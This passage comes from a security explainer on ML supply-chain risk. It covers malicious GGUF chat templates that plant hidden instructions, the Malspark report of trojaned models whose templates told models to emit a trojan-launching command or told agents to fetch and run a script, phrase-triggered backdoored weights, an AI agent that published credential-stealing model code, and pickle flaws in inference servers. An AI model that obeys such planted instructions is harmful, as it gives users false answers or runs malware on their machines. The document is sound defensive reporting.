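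Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families on four runtimes. When the phrase was present and the models were instructed to give subtly wrong answers, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average. Models told to include an attacker's web address did so more than 80% of the time. Without the phrase, the researchers measured no loss of quality, so a user who tried the model first would probably notice nothing.

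The consequences are more serious when the model controls tools. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents handle tasks such as banking and travel, the hidden instruction succeeded in 61% of cases with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the phrase, the rate was at most 0.8%. When the attack failed on Qwen3-8B, it was usually because the model kept to the user's task or ran out of space for its reasoning, not because it recognised the attack. On a second benchmark, one defence reduced Mistral-8B's rate from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

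The same attack works on models with safetensors weights. *BadTemplate* (2026), which tested the attack on six open and three closed models, notes that the template usually ships with the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model. In a safetensors repository, the template is typically in `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`, files that the safetensors loader never opens.

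Templates are at least readable, so a user can compare the one in a download with the one the model's maker published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this. They doubt that such comparisons would work across a whole site, because many people change templates for good reasons and each change would raise an alarm. But they found only 3,130 different templates in the 1.8 million GGUF files, so a site could review each one once and then look only at new ones. When they uploaded altered models, Hugging Face's scanners raised no warning. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio had committed to a remedy when the researchers published.

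### Memory errors in the GGUF parser

Memory errors do not depend on the template. Almost every part of a GGUF file begins with a length or count chosen by the file's author, such as the eight-byte length before the name of "w". A GGUF parser written in C or C++ that used these numbers without checking them could have the same two memory flaws as safetensors-cpp. GGUF also allows nested arrays, so a parser needs to limit their depth.

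llama.cpp's parser makes such checks. In the source code on Searchfox, for instance, it confirms that a metadata value holds enough bytes before returning one of its elements, and stops the program if it doesn't. An attacker could still use this to crash a service, as with the malformed safetensors files.

### The Malspark scan

Real attackers used malicious templates on Hugging Face in November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), a report from the security project Malspark, describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day.

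An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of the model files. Each contained a Windows trojan after the last tensor, in a part of the file that llama.cpp and LM Studio never read. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. The template contained an instruction to begin every reply with a command that would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. Users who loaded the model but did not run the command were not harmed.

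The other account, timdedid, had published three identical models aimed at AI agents. When a message contained a common English phrase, the template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

Mir2k uploaded its files with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, then changed the templates on 26 November. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that earlier downloads contain the trojan but not the instruction that triggers it. Someone who checked a template before the change and downloaded the model again afterwards would have received a different template.

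Düzgün acknowledges that the "victims" in the report's title are downloads. One person can download a model several times, and nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, gives a later count of 2,807 downloads and says the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories. About one repository in 45,000 was therefore found to be malicious. The true rate may be higher, because the scan looked for suspicious templates and appended data, and an attacker can hide malicious content elsewhere.

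Hugging Face disabled all five repositories. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German security article, reports that a copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama on 29 November, with 173 downloads. It also notes that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files smaller than 2 GB, which excludes most large models. One Mir2k file had half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, enough to mislead a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes, and the other contained a compressed copy of the trojan with no recognisable signature.

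### What the rule against unindexed bytes would have stopped

Suppose someone appends a program to the 144-byte GGUF file for "w". The tensor description places the data at bytes 128 to 143, so the runtime reads those and ignores the rest. The safetensors loader would reject a safetensors file with appended data, because it requires the last tensor to end at the end of the file. GGUF runtimes could make a similar check without changing the format, as long as they allowed for padding. Düzgün's scanner, gguf-radar, already looks for appended data and can rebuild a file without it.

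An attacker could get past the safetensors rule by declaring the trojan as a tensor of bytes, as with a hidden zip archive. A careful user might notice the odd header entry for a tensor with about 11 million elements.

Hiding the trojan inside genuine weights would leave no such clue. Düzgün traces this idea to EvilModel, a 2021 study that wrote malware into the lowest bits of a model's weights. Replacing the least significant byte of the first value in "w" would change it from 1 to at most about 1.00003. At one byte per F32 weight, the 11.47 MB trojan would fit in about 1% of the weights in a billion-weight model. The shapes, dtypes and offsets would remain correct.

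Hidden bytes, wherever they are, do nothing until another program extracts and runs them. Mir2k needed the template and a user willing to run the command to start its trojan. It could have left the trojan out of the file and told users to download it, much as timdedid used a template to tell agents to download a script. The safetensors rule removes a convenient hiding place, but the attack depended more on the template.

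### Repository code and the consent setting

A model repository for the Transformers library can contain Python code as well as weights. Developers often publish models with a new design before the library supports it, so they include the code that defines the network. The `auto_map` entry in the repository's `config.json` specifies which Python files Transformers should use. This code runs with the full permissions of whoever loads the model.

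Transformers users can allow code from a model repository to run by setting `trust_remote_code=True`; the library should block it when the value is `False`. The setting covers all code in the repository, so a user who enables it without reading the files takes much the same risk as someone loading an unrestricted pickle.

In November 2026 JFrog found an attacker exploiting users' consent to run a model's code. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent had published a model whose Python files stole passwords and access keys. The files ran before Transformers read any weights if the user had set `trust_remote_code=True`. The agent tested the model on its own machine and so published its own keys. A later model from the same account had no weights, and Hugging Face's site showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled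 the account's 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Refusing consent has not always been enough either. Researchers disclosed several flaws in 2026 in Transformers and in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models:

| Identifier | Library | What the flaw allowed | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers | a configuration file could run code despite `trust_remote_code=False` | before 5.3.0 | 5.3.0 |
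| CVE-2026-5241 | Transformers | the same, for one type of model | before 5.5.0 | 5.5.0 |
| CVE-2026-80047 | Transformers | the library saved a repository's Python file before asking for consent | 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 | none by 1 September 2026 |
| CVE-2026-44827, CVE-2026-45804 and CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers | a repository could run code without consent | before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 |

CVE-2026-4372 affected the ordinary way of loading a model. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) quotes the vulnerability's discoverers at Pluto Security: "No special flags. No warnings." OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* attributes the vulnerability to Transformers accepting internal settings from the configuration file without proper filtering and running downloaded code without a sandbox.

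GitLab lists every version of Transformers before 5.3.0 as affected. Tarre (2026), in *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*, reports Pluto's narrower range of 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. According to a news article reposted on longform.social, Hugging Face released the fix on 3 March without mentioning the flaw, which Pluto disclosed in June. Users had no particular reason to upgrade during those three months, and vulnerable versions still made up about a quarter of weekly installations.

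Upgrading Transformers to 5.3.0 did not protect users from CVE-2026-5241, which involved LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* explains that Transformers took the consent setting for part of the model from the downloaded configuration. A repository's author could therefore consent on behalf of a user who had refused. GitLab lists 5.5.0 as the fixed version.

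CVE-2026-80047 is less serious because Transformers still asks before running the code. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) reports that the Python file stays in a local cache even if the user refuses. Transformers might then use that copy during a later load that the user does trust. CERT/CC advised users to inspect or clear the cache. It had received no statement from Hugging Face when it published the flaw on 1 September.

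The three Diffusers flaws had a common cause. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports Zafran Security's finding that the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so under some conditions the loader found code that the check had missed. CVE-2026-45804 could be exploited only if a user was downloading the model for the first time and the repository changed between two requests about 0.3 seconds apart. Part of CVE-2026-44513 affected models loaded from a local copy, where the check did not run.

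Version 0.38.0, released on 1 May, moved the check to the step that loads the code. ONNX's developers took a similar approach to file paths by having the operating system check and open a file in one operation. Mascellino adds that Zafran reported a similar flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face has acknowledged.

Setting `use_safetensors=True` would not have prevented any of these flaws, because it controls only which weight files the library opens. Calling the safetensors library directly avoids them, but the user must then supply the code for the network. If a model cannot run without its own code, a user can read that code, pin the repository to an exact version so that the code cannot change later, and run it in a sandbox that contains no passwords or keys.

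### Who made the weights

Even with no custom code and a harmless template, a model's weights can make it behave badly. Researchers have trained language models to act normally until a particular phrase appears, and such a model passes every check in the safetensors loader. The file's structure also gives no evidence of who trained the model.

A cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from a file's contents, lets a user confirm that a download is identical to a version someone has already examined. KIberblick stresses that a matching hash does not show that the version was harmless. If a user knows that a key belongs to a particular company, a valid digital signature made with it shows that someone with access to the key approved exactly those bytes. An attacker who took over the company's Hugging Face account could still upload a new file, but could not sign it without the key.

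The signature needs to cover the template, configuration and Python files as well as the weights. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains how to sign commits, which cover all of these files. But Fogel and colleagues found that people redistribute GGUF files without signatures or any record of how they were made. Quantising a model also changes its bytes, so the original company's signature no longer matches. The person who made the GGUF file can sign it, but users must either trust that person too or repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare the results.

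## Pickle messages inside inference servers

An inference server may still unpickle data from other sources even if the company running it loads signed safetensors weights, uses a harmless chat template and refuses all custom code. Programs that serve large language models run as several processes, and many of those processes have sent each other Python objects as pickles. These pickles arrive over a network connection while the server is running, so an attack doesn't require anyone to download a malicious file.

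### Why serving a model takes several processes

An inference server takes prompts from many users at once and returns the model's answers. In vLLM, an API server accepts web requests, prepares the text and any images, and streams the answers back. It exchanges messages with an engine core, which schedules the model's work. Worker processes run the model, commonly one per GPU, according to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*.

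A model too large for one GPU needs several workers. In tensor parallelism, the GPUs divide every large matrix between them. Suppose two GPUs each hold one column of "w". To multiply "w" by the vector (1, 1), one GPU calculates (1, 3) and the other (2, 4), and adding these gives the answer, (3, 7). Neither GPU can finish the calculation alone, so they exchange partial results throughout the network's layers. The largest models need more GPUs than one machine holds, so their workers also have to communicate between machines.

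Mini-SGLang, a small version of SGLang, passes tensors between GPUs with NCCL, Nvidia's library for that purpose. For control messages it uses ZeroMQ, a messaging library that many inference servers have adopted. A request takes this route:

| From | To | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| API server | tokenizer | the user's text |
| tokenizer | first GPU's scheduler | numbers that stand for pieces of the text, and settings such as the maximum length of the answer |
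| first GPU's scheduler | other GPUs' schedulers | the requests to process next |
| each GPU | the other GPUs | partial results, through NCCL |
| first GPU's scheduler | detokenizer | the numbers of the new pieces of text |
| detokenizer | API server | text for the user |

Some deployments also move the KV cache between machines. This cache holds intermediate results for the text the model has already processed, so the model doesn't have to repeat that work for every new word.

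Control messages consist mostly of numbers, text and settings, which the receiver can rebuild without running a program. Developers used pickle anyway because it was convenient, which was also why it had become common in model files.

### How a socket leads to pickle

A program receives ZeroMQ messages through a socket, which it binds to a network address. If the address is 127.0.0.1, only programs on the same machine can connect. If it is 0.0.0.0, or an asterisk in ZeroMQ's notation, the socket listens on all of the machine's network interfaces. Unless the developers add authentication, ZeroMQ then accepts messages from any program that can reach the machine.

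ZeroMQ delivers bytes and leaves the application to interpret them. Its Python library, pyzmq, offers a shortcut called `recv_pyobj`, which receives a message and passes its bytes to `pickle.loads`. Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running programs, reproduces the function's two-line body, which doesn't check who sent the message or what it contains.

If the 45-byte pickle that prints "hello" arrived at such a socket, the server would print "hello". The sender would not need a password or even a valid request. Harmful code would run with the server's permissions, which usually give access to the model's weights and users' prompts, and sometimes to passwords for other systems.

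A program that calls ZeroMQ's ordinary `recv` and then unpickles the result has the same flaw. SGLang did this in a component that Orca Security, a cloud security company, examined in 2026.

### The ShadowMQ flaws

Oligo Security found the problem in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models. Llama Stack's default inference code called `recv_pyobj` on a socket that other machines could reach. People who used Llama Stack with an outside service such as AWS Bedrock were not affected. According to Oligo's *CVE-2024-50050*, the company reported the flaw on 29 September, and on 10 October Meta released a version that used JSON instead of pickle.

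The Python 2.2 manual warned against unpickling strings from a network socket, but many developers evidently didn't realize this applied to `recv_pyobj`. pyzmq's maintainer agreed that the function was only for trusted sources and said that Meta, not pyzmq, had chosen to use it on an open socket. The project then added a clear warning to its documentation and changed its examples to sign their messages.

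Oligo Security later found pickle on unauthenticated ZeroMQ sockets in five other inference servers: vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max, and Microsoft's research system Sarathi-Serve. In November 2025 Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ and attributed its spread to copied code. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with a comment that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular's developers borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang.

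Vulnerability scanners compare the names and versions of installed packages with published advisories, so they can miss a flaw that one project has copied from another. An advisory for vLLM doesn't alert someone who runs SGLang, even if both programs contain the same vulnerable code.

Oligo Security's evidence doesn't support The Hacker News's description of the Llama Stack flaw as the root cause of the others. Oligo's researchers first noticed the problem in Llama Stack, but the copying they document starts with vLLM. They don't say where Nvidia's developers got their code. Calling `recv_pyobj` takes only one line, so two teams could easily have made the same mistake independently.

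The following table also includes a similar vLLM flaw, CVE-2025-32444, which is not on Oligo Security's list.

| System | Identifier | Channel that accepted pickles | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | socket of the default inference code | before 0.0.41 | JSON messages |
| vLLM with Mooncake | CVE-2025-32444 | ZeroMQ sockets of the Mooncake integration | 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 | version 0.8.5 |
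| vLLM's old V0 engine | CVE-2025-30165 | messages from the primary machine to the others | 0.5.2 to 0.9.2 | no repair, but a new engine became the default in 0.8.0 |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | socket between processes of the Python executor | before 0.18.2 | authenticated messages |
| Modular Max | CVE-2025-60455 | socket of the KV Cache Agent | before 25.6 | MessagePack messages |
| Sarathi-Serve | none | ZeroMQ sockets | not listed | none by November 2025 |
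| SGLang | none for this report | ZeroMQ sockets | not listed | incomplete by November 2025 |

vLLM's developers wrote that they had "decided not to fix this issue" in the V0 engine, although Oligo Security counts the flaw as fixed. They explained in their advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), that a fix would have required extensive changes to an engine that was already off by default. The new V1 engine doesn't have the flaw.

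The records also differ on which versions are affected. OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) gives 0.8.5.post1 as the last vulnerable version, while the 2026 entry extends the range to 0.9.2. A user who relied on the earlier record, upgraded to 0.9 and kept the V0 engine on was still at risk.

### Which sockets an outsider could reach

Most of these flaws affected only servers with a particular feature or layout. vLLM's V0 flaw required tensor parallelism across several machines, which its developers didn't expect to be common. The Modular flaw required an option that the developers had labelled experimental, according to OSV's *GHSA-7xcv-9j6c-2fmc* (2025). According to Nvidia's description of the TensorRT-LLM flaw, reproduced by GCVE (2025), an attacker would need local access to the server.

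Once a user switched on the feature, the socket was sometimes open to everyone. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-42* (2025) reports that the Mooncake sockets in vLLM listened on all network interfaces, so only a firewall or a private network would have kept outsiders away. Among the 2024 and 2025 cases, only Llama Stack was vulnerable without the user switching on a feature, because the flaw was in its default inference code.

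The risk also depends on which machine opens the connection. In vLLM's V0 engine, the secondary machines connect to the primary one and unpickle what it broadcasts. An attacker therefore can't send them a message directly, and has to control the primary machine or redirect the secondary machines' traffic to a different one.

The primary machine's socket was easier to reach. OSV's *GHSA-9f8f-2vmf-885j* explains that vLLM opened it on all interfaces in every multi-machine deployment, even those that didn't use it. Anyone who connected would have received the same broadcasts as the secondary machines. vLLM's developers considered this internal data useless to an attacker, and receiving a pickle doesn't let the recipient run code on the sender's machine.

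Oligo Security found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet and said some clearly belonged to production inference servers. But ZeroMQ has many other uses, and its opening exchange looks the same whether or not the program behind it uses pickle. The number of inference servers that strangers could have attacked this way is therefore unknown.

### New flaws in SGLang and LightLLM

SGLang's incomplete fixes left many uses of pickle in its code. Orca Security counted more than 20 calls to `pickle.loads`, and in February 2026 its researcher Igor Stepansky reported two that an attacker could reach over a network.

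CVE-2026-3059 was in the broker for multimodal generation, which produces images and video. The broker starts automatically with the multimodal server and listens on all interfaces. SGLang had a setting for the broker's address, but the code ignored it. CVE-2026-3060 was in a feature that runs the model's encoder separately from the scheduler and sends data between them. Servers that handle only text don't open either socket unless someone switches on these features. Orca Security knew of no attacks using the flaws when it published them in March.

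SGLang's maintainers had not replied to Orca Security or CERT/CC by then. A week later, an outside contributor publicly proposed replacing ordinary unpickling with SGLang's restricted unpickler. The proposal, *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989* (zwang86, 2026), originally covered the two network flaws and a third in a script for replaying crash records. After a reviewer pointed out that attackers could bypass the restricted unpickler, the contributor limited the change to the script and left the network flaws for later.

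CERT/CC says version 0.5.10 addresses all three flaws, but it cites only this code change. SGLang's developers may have fixed the sockets in a separate change. Until an operator confirms that in the code, it is safer to treat both sockets as vulnerable and block access to them.

Two more reports followed within four months. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) describes CVE-2026-7301, in which the multimodal scheduler unpickles messages from its own socket. According to Antiproof, the company that found the flaw, the default address in the code is 127.0.0.1, but every serving example in SGLang's official installation guide sets it to 0.0.0.0, so someone who followed the guide would have opened the socket without meaning to. CERT/CC says less precisely that the socket listens on all interfaces by default.

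In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported CVE-2026-14890, which affects how SGLang runs large models made partly of many smaller networks called experts. SGLang can spread these experts across GPUs, and a backup feature for such models accepted pickles from any machine that could reach its socket. By then SGLang's developers had begun to replace pickle with MessagePack, and users could switch pickle off with `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC`, but pickle was still on by default.

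LightLLM, another inference server, had a similar flaw that did not involve ZeroMQ. Its Config Server accepts connections over WebSocket, a protocol for continuous two-way messages on the web. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026), one of the Config Server's endpoints unpickled the first message from any client without authentication.

| System | Identifier | When an attacker could reach it | Affected versions | Recorded fix |
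|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | CVE-2026-3059 | multimodal generation is on | 0.5.5 to 0.5.9 | 0.5.10, according to CERT/CC |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-3060 | the separate encoder feature is on | 0.5.5 to 0.5.9 | 0.5.10, according to CERT/CC |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-7301 | multimodal generation is on and the address is 0.0.0.0 | 0.5.5 to 0.5.12 | none by May 2026 |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-7304 | custom logit processors are on | 0.4.1.post7 and later | none by May 2026 |
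| SGLang | CVE-2026-14890 | the expert backup feature is on | up to 0.5.14 | none by July 2026 |
| LightLLM | CVE-2026-90919 | the Config Server's port is open | up to 1.2.0 | none listed in September 2026 |

The upper ends of these ranges may only be the newest versions at the time of the report, so a version after 0.5.12 isn't necessarily free of CVE-2026-7301. Action1, which sells patching software, says on its page *CVE-2026-14890* that a patch for that flaw is available. That contradicts CERT/CC unless SGLang's developers released one after July. Sarathi-Serve, LightLLM and the two SGLang flaws from May have no fix on record.

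### The argument that the internal network is trusted

Developers of inference servers often reply that outsiders should never be able to reach these sockets. vLLM's *Security* calls all communication between its machines "insecure by default" and tells operators to put the machines on an isolated network. An SGLang maintainer who reviewed the 2026 fix wrote that the flaws were less severe than their ratings suggested, because inference services usually run on guarded networks in data centres.

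vLLM's warning also covers PyTorch's distributed computing system and KV cache transfers, so removing pickle from the ZeroMQ messages would not make an exposed cluster safe. A properly isolated network stops outsiders from reaching any of these channels.

Severity ratings have varied with assumptions about an attacker's access. Meta rated the Llama Stack flaw 6.3 out of 10, while the security company Snyk rated it 9.3. In May 2026 Nvidia disclosed two more unpickling flaws in TensorRT-LLM, CVE-2025-33255 and CVE-2026-24142, and fixed them in version 1.2. Corgea notes that Nvidia rated them 7.5 and 6.3, assuming that an attacker already had some local access, while the US vulnerability database rated both 9.8, assuming that anyone on the network could exploit them.

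Network isolation can fail without the operator noticing. vLLM's PyNcclPipe, a channel for KV caches, was meant to use only a private address chosen by the operator. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, the underlying PyTorch component listened on all interfaces regardless of that address. SGLang's broker also ignored its address setting. Operators who relied on these settings without a separate firewall left the services more exposed than they intended.

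A pickle can also reach the server in an ordinary web request. CVE-2026-7304 concerns SGLang's custom logit processors, functions that adjust the model's scores for each possible next piece of text. If this feature is on, a user can include such a function in a request. The request is JSON, but one of its strings contains data for dill, a relative of pickle, and the server loads it. Isolating the internal network doesn't prevent this, because users need access to the web address to send prompts. The feature is off by default, but Antiproof found that SGLang's documentation recommends it for serving two popular models, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.

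The trusted-network argument is weakest once an attacker has taken over one machine. Suppose a model runs on four machines and a malicious Python file from a model repository compromises one of them. The attacker can read that machine's share of the weights and return wrong results. If the machines exchange only data, the other three read its messages as numbers and text, so the attacker could still send them false values but would need a bug in the parser to go further. If they exchange pickles, any machine that unpickles a message from the compromised one runs the attacker's code and can then be used to attack others the same way.

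How far an attack can spread depends on which processes unpickle messages and from whom. In vLLM's V0 engine, a compromised primary machine could take over all the others, and the developers' advisory calls the flaw an "escalation point". A compromised secondary machine couldn't attack the primary through the same channel, because pickles traveled only from the primary to the secondaries. SGLang's broker was more dangerous in this respect because it accepted pickles from any machine on the network, including machines that weren't involved in serving the model.

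Corgea points out that an attacker may not have to break into a GPU cluster where different customers or teams submit their own jobs. One of the 2026 TensorRT-LLM flaws involved handles, which let one process use weights that another has already placed in a GPU's memory. TensorRT-LLM unpickled these handles when it updated a model's weights, so a job on a shared cluster that could alter the handles could run code in another worker.

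The argument is strongest when all the processes run on one machine under the same user account. An attacker who controls one of them can usually already read the others' files and interfere with them, so sending pickles over a local socket adds little risk. However, many operators run each process in its own container to limit the damage from a break-in, and a socket that accepts pickles lets an attacker move from one container to another.

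## What can replace pickle between processes

Most messages inside an inference server contain only data, so developers can stop pickling them without losing anything. Pickle is harder to replace in the few messages that make another process run a function.

| Traffic | Example | What the message has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Small structured messages | a new request, or the number of a generated token | values of known types |
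| Large tensors | a processed image, or part of the KV cache | a dtype, a shape and the raw bytes |
| Remote function calls | an order to every worker to reload its weights | a function's name and arguments, or the function's code |

JSON, MessagePack and Protocol Buffers handle small structured messages well. For tensors, the main concern is avoiding unnecessary copies. A remote function call can also be sent as plain data if the receiver already has the function, because the message needs only the function's name and arguments. But developers sometimes want workers to run a function that isn't installed on them, and then the name isn't enough.

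vLLM allows both. Its `collective_rpc`, which runs a function on every worker, accepts either the name of a method or a Python function. vLLM sends a name as a string, but it serialises a function with cloudpickle, a relative of pickle that can store a function's code as well as its name. The worker rebuilds the function and calls it. A researcher can use this to try out a new way of changing a model's weights on dozens of GPUs without installing anything on them. A data-only format can't offer this, because the convenience comes from sending code.

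Sending names can also be dangerous. A vLLM worker looks up the name among all its methods, so the caller can run any of them. In development mode, the server also exposes `collective_rpc` at a web address that vLLM's security guide calls "extremely dangerous".

### vLLM's MessagePack messages

vLLM's API server and engine core exchange MessagePack messages over ZeroMQ. They encode and decode these messages with msgspec, a Python library that checks each value against a declared type and raises an error if it doesn't fit. This gives the two processes a schema, which MessagePack itself lacks.

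In vLLM's current code, the class for a new request, `EngineCoreRequest`, has 23 fields, including the request's ID, prompt, sampling settings and priority. msgspec writes their values as an array in a fixed order, without the field names. This saves space, but both processes need compatible versions of the class, because a new field in the middle would shift all the later ones. A separate byte gives the message type, such as 00 for adding a request and 01 for cancelling one.

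vLLM's encoder turns a tensor into an array of three items: dtype, shape and data. If the data take up less than 256 bytes, they go inside the message as a MessagePack extension of type 3. The tensor "w" then takes 30 bytes:

```
93                              array with three elements
a7 66 6c 6f 61 74 33 32         "float32"
92 02 02                        shape [2, 2]
d8 03                           extension of exactly 16 bytes, type 3
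00 00 80 3f 00 00 00 40
00 00 40 40 00 00 80 40         the values
```

Flax needed 36 bytes because it also stored the tensor's name and wrapped the array in an extension of its own. vLLM doesn't need the name because the tensor's position in the request shows what it is for.

The sender puts the bytes of each larger tensor outside the MessagePack data, in a separate part of the same ZeroMQ message. The third item is then that part's number, such as 1. The sender can pass ZeroMQ a pointer to the tensor's memory instead of copying the bytes into one long message. The receiver can also use the bytes without copying them, but according to a comment in the code, a NumPy array created this way keeps the whole received message in memory.

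vLLM handles prompts the same way. Its client packs the prompt's token numbers, which stand for pieces of text, into an array of 32-bit integers. If the prompt has 64 tokens or more, the array reaches the 256-byte threshold and the client sends it separately. The engine can then read a prompt of 100,000 tokens as one block of 400,000 bytes, without creating 100,000 Python integers.

Programs in other languages can read these messages too. Inferact's *vllm-frontend-rs*, a Rust replacement for the Python API server, exchanges MessagePack messages with the Python engine over ZeroMQ. Simpson lists a Rust frontend as an optional part of vLLM in December 2026. To read pickles, the Rust program would have needed its own version of the pickle machine and of every Python class in the messages.

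vLLM's decoder still uses a few names from the message to find Python objects. It looks up a tensor's dtype in the `torch` module, then checks that the result really is a dtype. The check is an `assert` statement, which Python skips when someone runs it with the optimisation option `-O`. For images and other media, the decoder takes the name of a method from the message, finds it in a class called `MultiModalFieldConfig`, and calls it with arguments from the message. This is much narrower than pickle's REDUCE, which can call anything that Python can import, but a list of permitted method names would be safer.

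### Where vLLM still uses pickle

By default, the MessagePack encoder raises an error when it is given an object it can't convert to data. If an operator sets the environment variable `VLLM_ALLOW_INSECURE_SERIALIZATION` to 1, the encoder instead stores functions as cloudpickle data in extension type 2 and other unsupported objects as pickles in extension type 1.

The receiver's setting matters more than the sender's, because an attacker can write a message containing either extension without using vLLM's encoder. The decoder rejects both extensions when the setting is off. If it is on, the 45-byte pickle from earlier would print "hello" as soon as the decoder reached it. The setting also allows some replies to name a Python module and a class, which the decoder then imports. vLLM logs a warning when the setting is on.

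vLLM still uses pickle when the setting is off. The setting covers messages between the API server and the engine core, but the engine sends instructions to its workers through a separate queue. vLLM's code pickles every message in that queue, and no setting changes this. Workers on the same machine read the pickles from shared memory, or from a local socket if a message doesn't fit in a 24 MiB slot. Workers on other machines receive them over the network through ZeroMQ.

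In their advisory for the flaw in vLLM's old V0 engine, the developers described the newer V1 engine as unaffected. But if a current deployment uses this queue between machines, its remote workers face the same risk as the secondary machines did in V0.

The queue probably still uses pickle because it carries remote function calls. Each message from `collective_rpc` contains a method, its arguments and the number of the worker that should reply. The arguments can be almost any Python objects, so the developers can't replace pickle there until they decide which types to support.

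Two other routes bypass the MessagePack setting. vLLM can optionally pass tensors between local processes through a PyTorch queue, with only a small reference in the MessagePack message. PyTorch's queues are built on Python's multiprocessing queues, which pickle the objects they carry. vLLM also keeps compiled code and other results in cache directories. According to its security guide, vLLM loads these files without checking their integrity, and some of the formats can run code. An attacker who controls one machine can therefore use a shared cache directory to attack the others, even if the machines never exchange pickles over the network.

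### What serialisation costs

The measurements available for vLLM suggest that copying affects speed more than the format does, so developers may have less reason to keep pickle for its speed. njhill (2025) changed the worker queue to send buffers of at least 1 MiB alongside the pickle instead of inside it. The test used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on one GPU. Most of the 5,000 requests required output in a given JSON structure, so the engine had to send the workers large arrays marking the permitted tokens.

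| Measure | Buffers inside the pickle | Large buffers sent separately |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per second | 59.55 | 70.15 |
| Mean time to the first token | 328 ms | 251 ms |
| Mean time for each later token | 96 ms | 80 ms |

Throughput rose by 18%, although the server used pickle in both tests. A workload without these large arrays would probably gain less.

The difference can be much greater with images. In a 2025 bug report, a vLLM user timed version 0.8.3 with up to 100 images. Processing 100 images took 4 minutes 30 seconds, which fell to 24 seconds after the user changed how vLLM serialised the tensors. With a single image, the changed version was slightly slower, at 1.34 seconds instead of 1.21. The user attributed the gain to Python pickling NumPy arrays faster than PyTorch tensors.

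Neither test compares pickle with MessagePack on the same server, so neither shows which is faster. But they show that a data-only format could easily be slower than pickle if developers copied each tensor several times.

### JSON in Llama Stack

Meta replaced pickle with JSON in Llama Stack's sockets. According to BeyondMachines' *ShadowMQ exploit pattern reported in major AI frameworks enables remote code execution*, the new code uses Pydantic, a Python library that checks JSON against declared classes, much as msgspec does for MessagePack.

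JSON works well for prompts, settings and generated text. Developers can read the messages when debugging, and every common programming language has a parser. JSON suits tensors less well, because Base64 turns 8,192 bytes into 10,924 characters, a third more, and the sender has to encode them and the receiver decode them.

### gRPC between gateways and engines

gRPC is a framework for remote calls that Google developed, and it normally sends Protocol Buffers messages. The schema lists the functions that a client may call, along with the types of their arguments and results. A client can't add a function to that list, so gRPC provides remote calls without sending code.

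vLLM's gRPC server has six functions. They generate text, produce embeddings (which the documentation marks as still to do), check that the server is working, cancel a request, and return information about the model or the server. In an example from llm-d, a project for running inference servers on clusters, the request consists of an ID, the text "Hello" and a limit of ten tokens. The response contains ten token numbers.

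Several projects can share one set of schemas. SMG, a gateway that forwards users' requests to inference servers, publishes a package with schemas for SGLang, vLLM and TensorRT-LLM. The gateway handles the text and exchanges only token numbers with the inference server. PyTorch reports that vLLM and TensorRT-LLM have adopted the protocol. NVIDIA's *KServe gRPC frontend* documents another gRPC interface, in the company's Dynamo software. It has one function for single requests and another for a stream of requests and responses.

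These interfaces connect an engine to a gateway or to users, but the engine can still use pickle for messages to its own workers. vLLM's gRPC port, which opens only if the operator enables it, has no authentication or encryption. An attacker who reached it could use the GPUs for free or exploit a bug to crash the server, but the interface has no function for sending Python code.

### Authenticated pickles in TensorRT-LLM

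Nvidia kept pickle in TensorRT-LLM and added authentication to its messages. The processes share a secret key. The sender uses the key to calculate a short code, called an HMAC, from each message and attaches the result. The receiver repeats the calculation and unpickles the message only if the codes match.

Someone without the key can't produce a valid HMAC, so the receiver would discard their "hello" pickle without loading it. But if a process with the key sent the same pickle, the receiver would load it and print "hello". An attacker who takes over one worker also gets its key and can run code on any process that accepts messages authenticated with that key. An HMAC also doesn't hide a message's contents, and someone could record a valid message and send it again unless it includes a number or time that the receiver checks.

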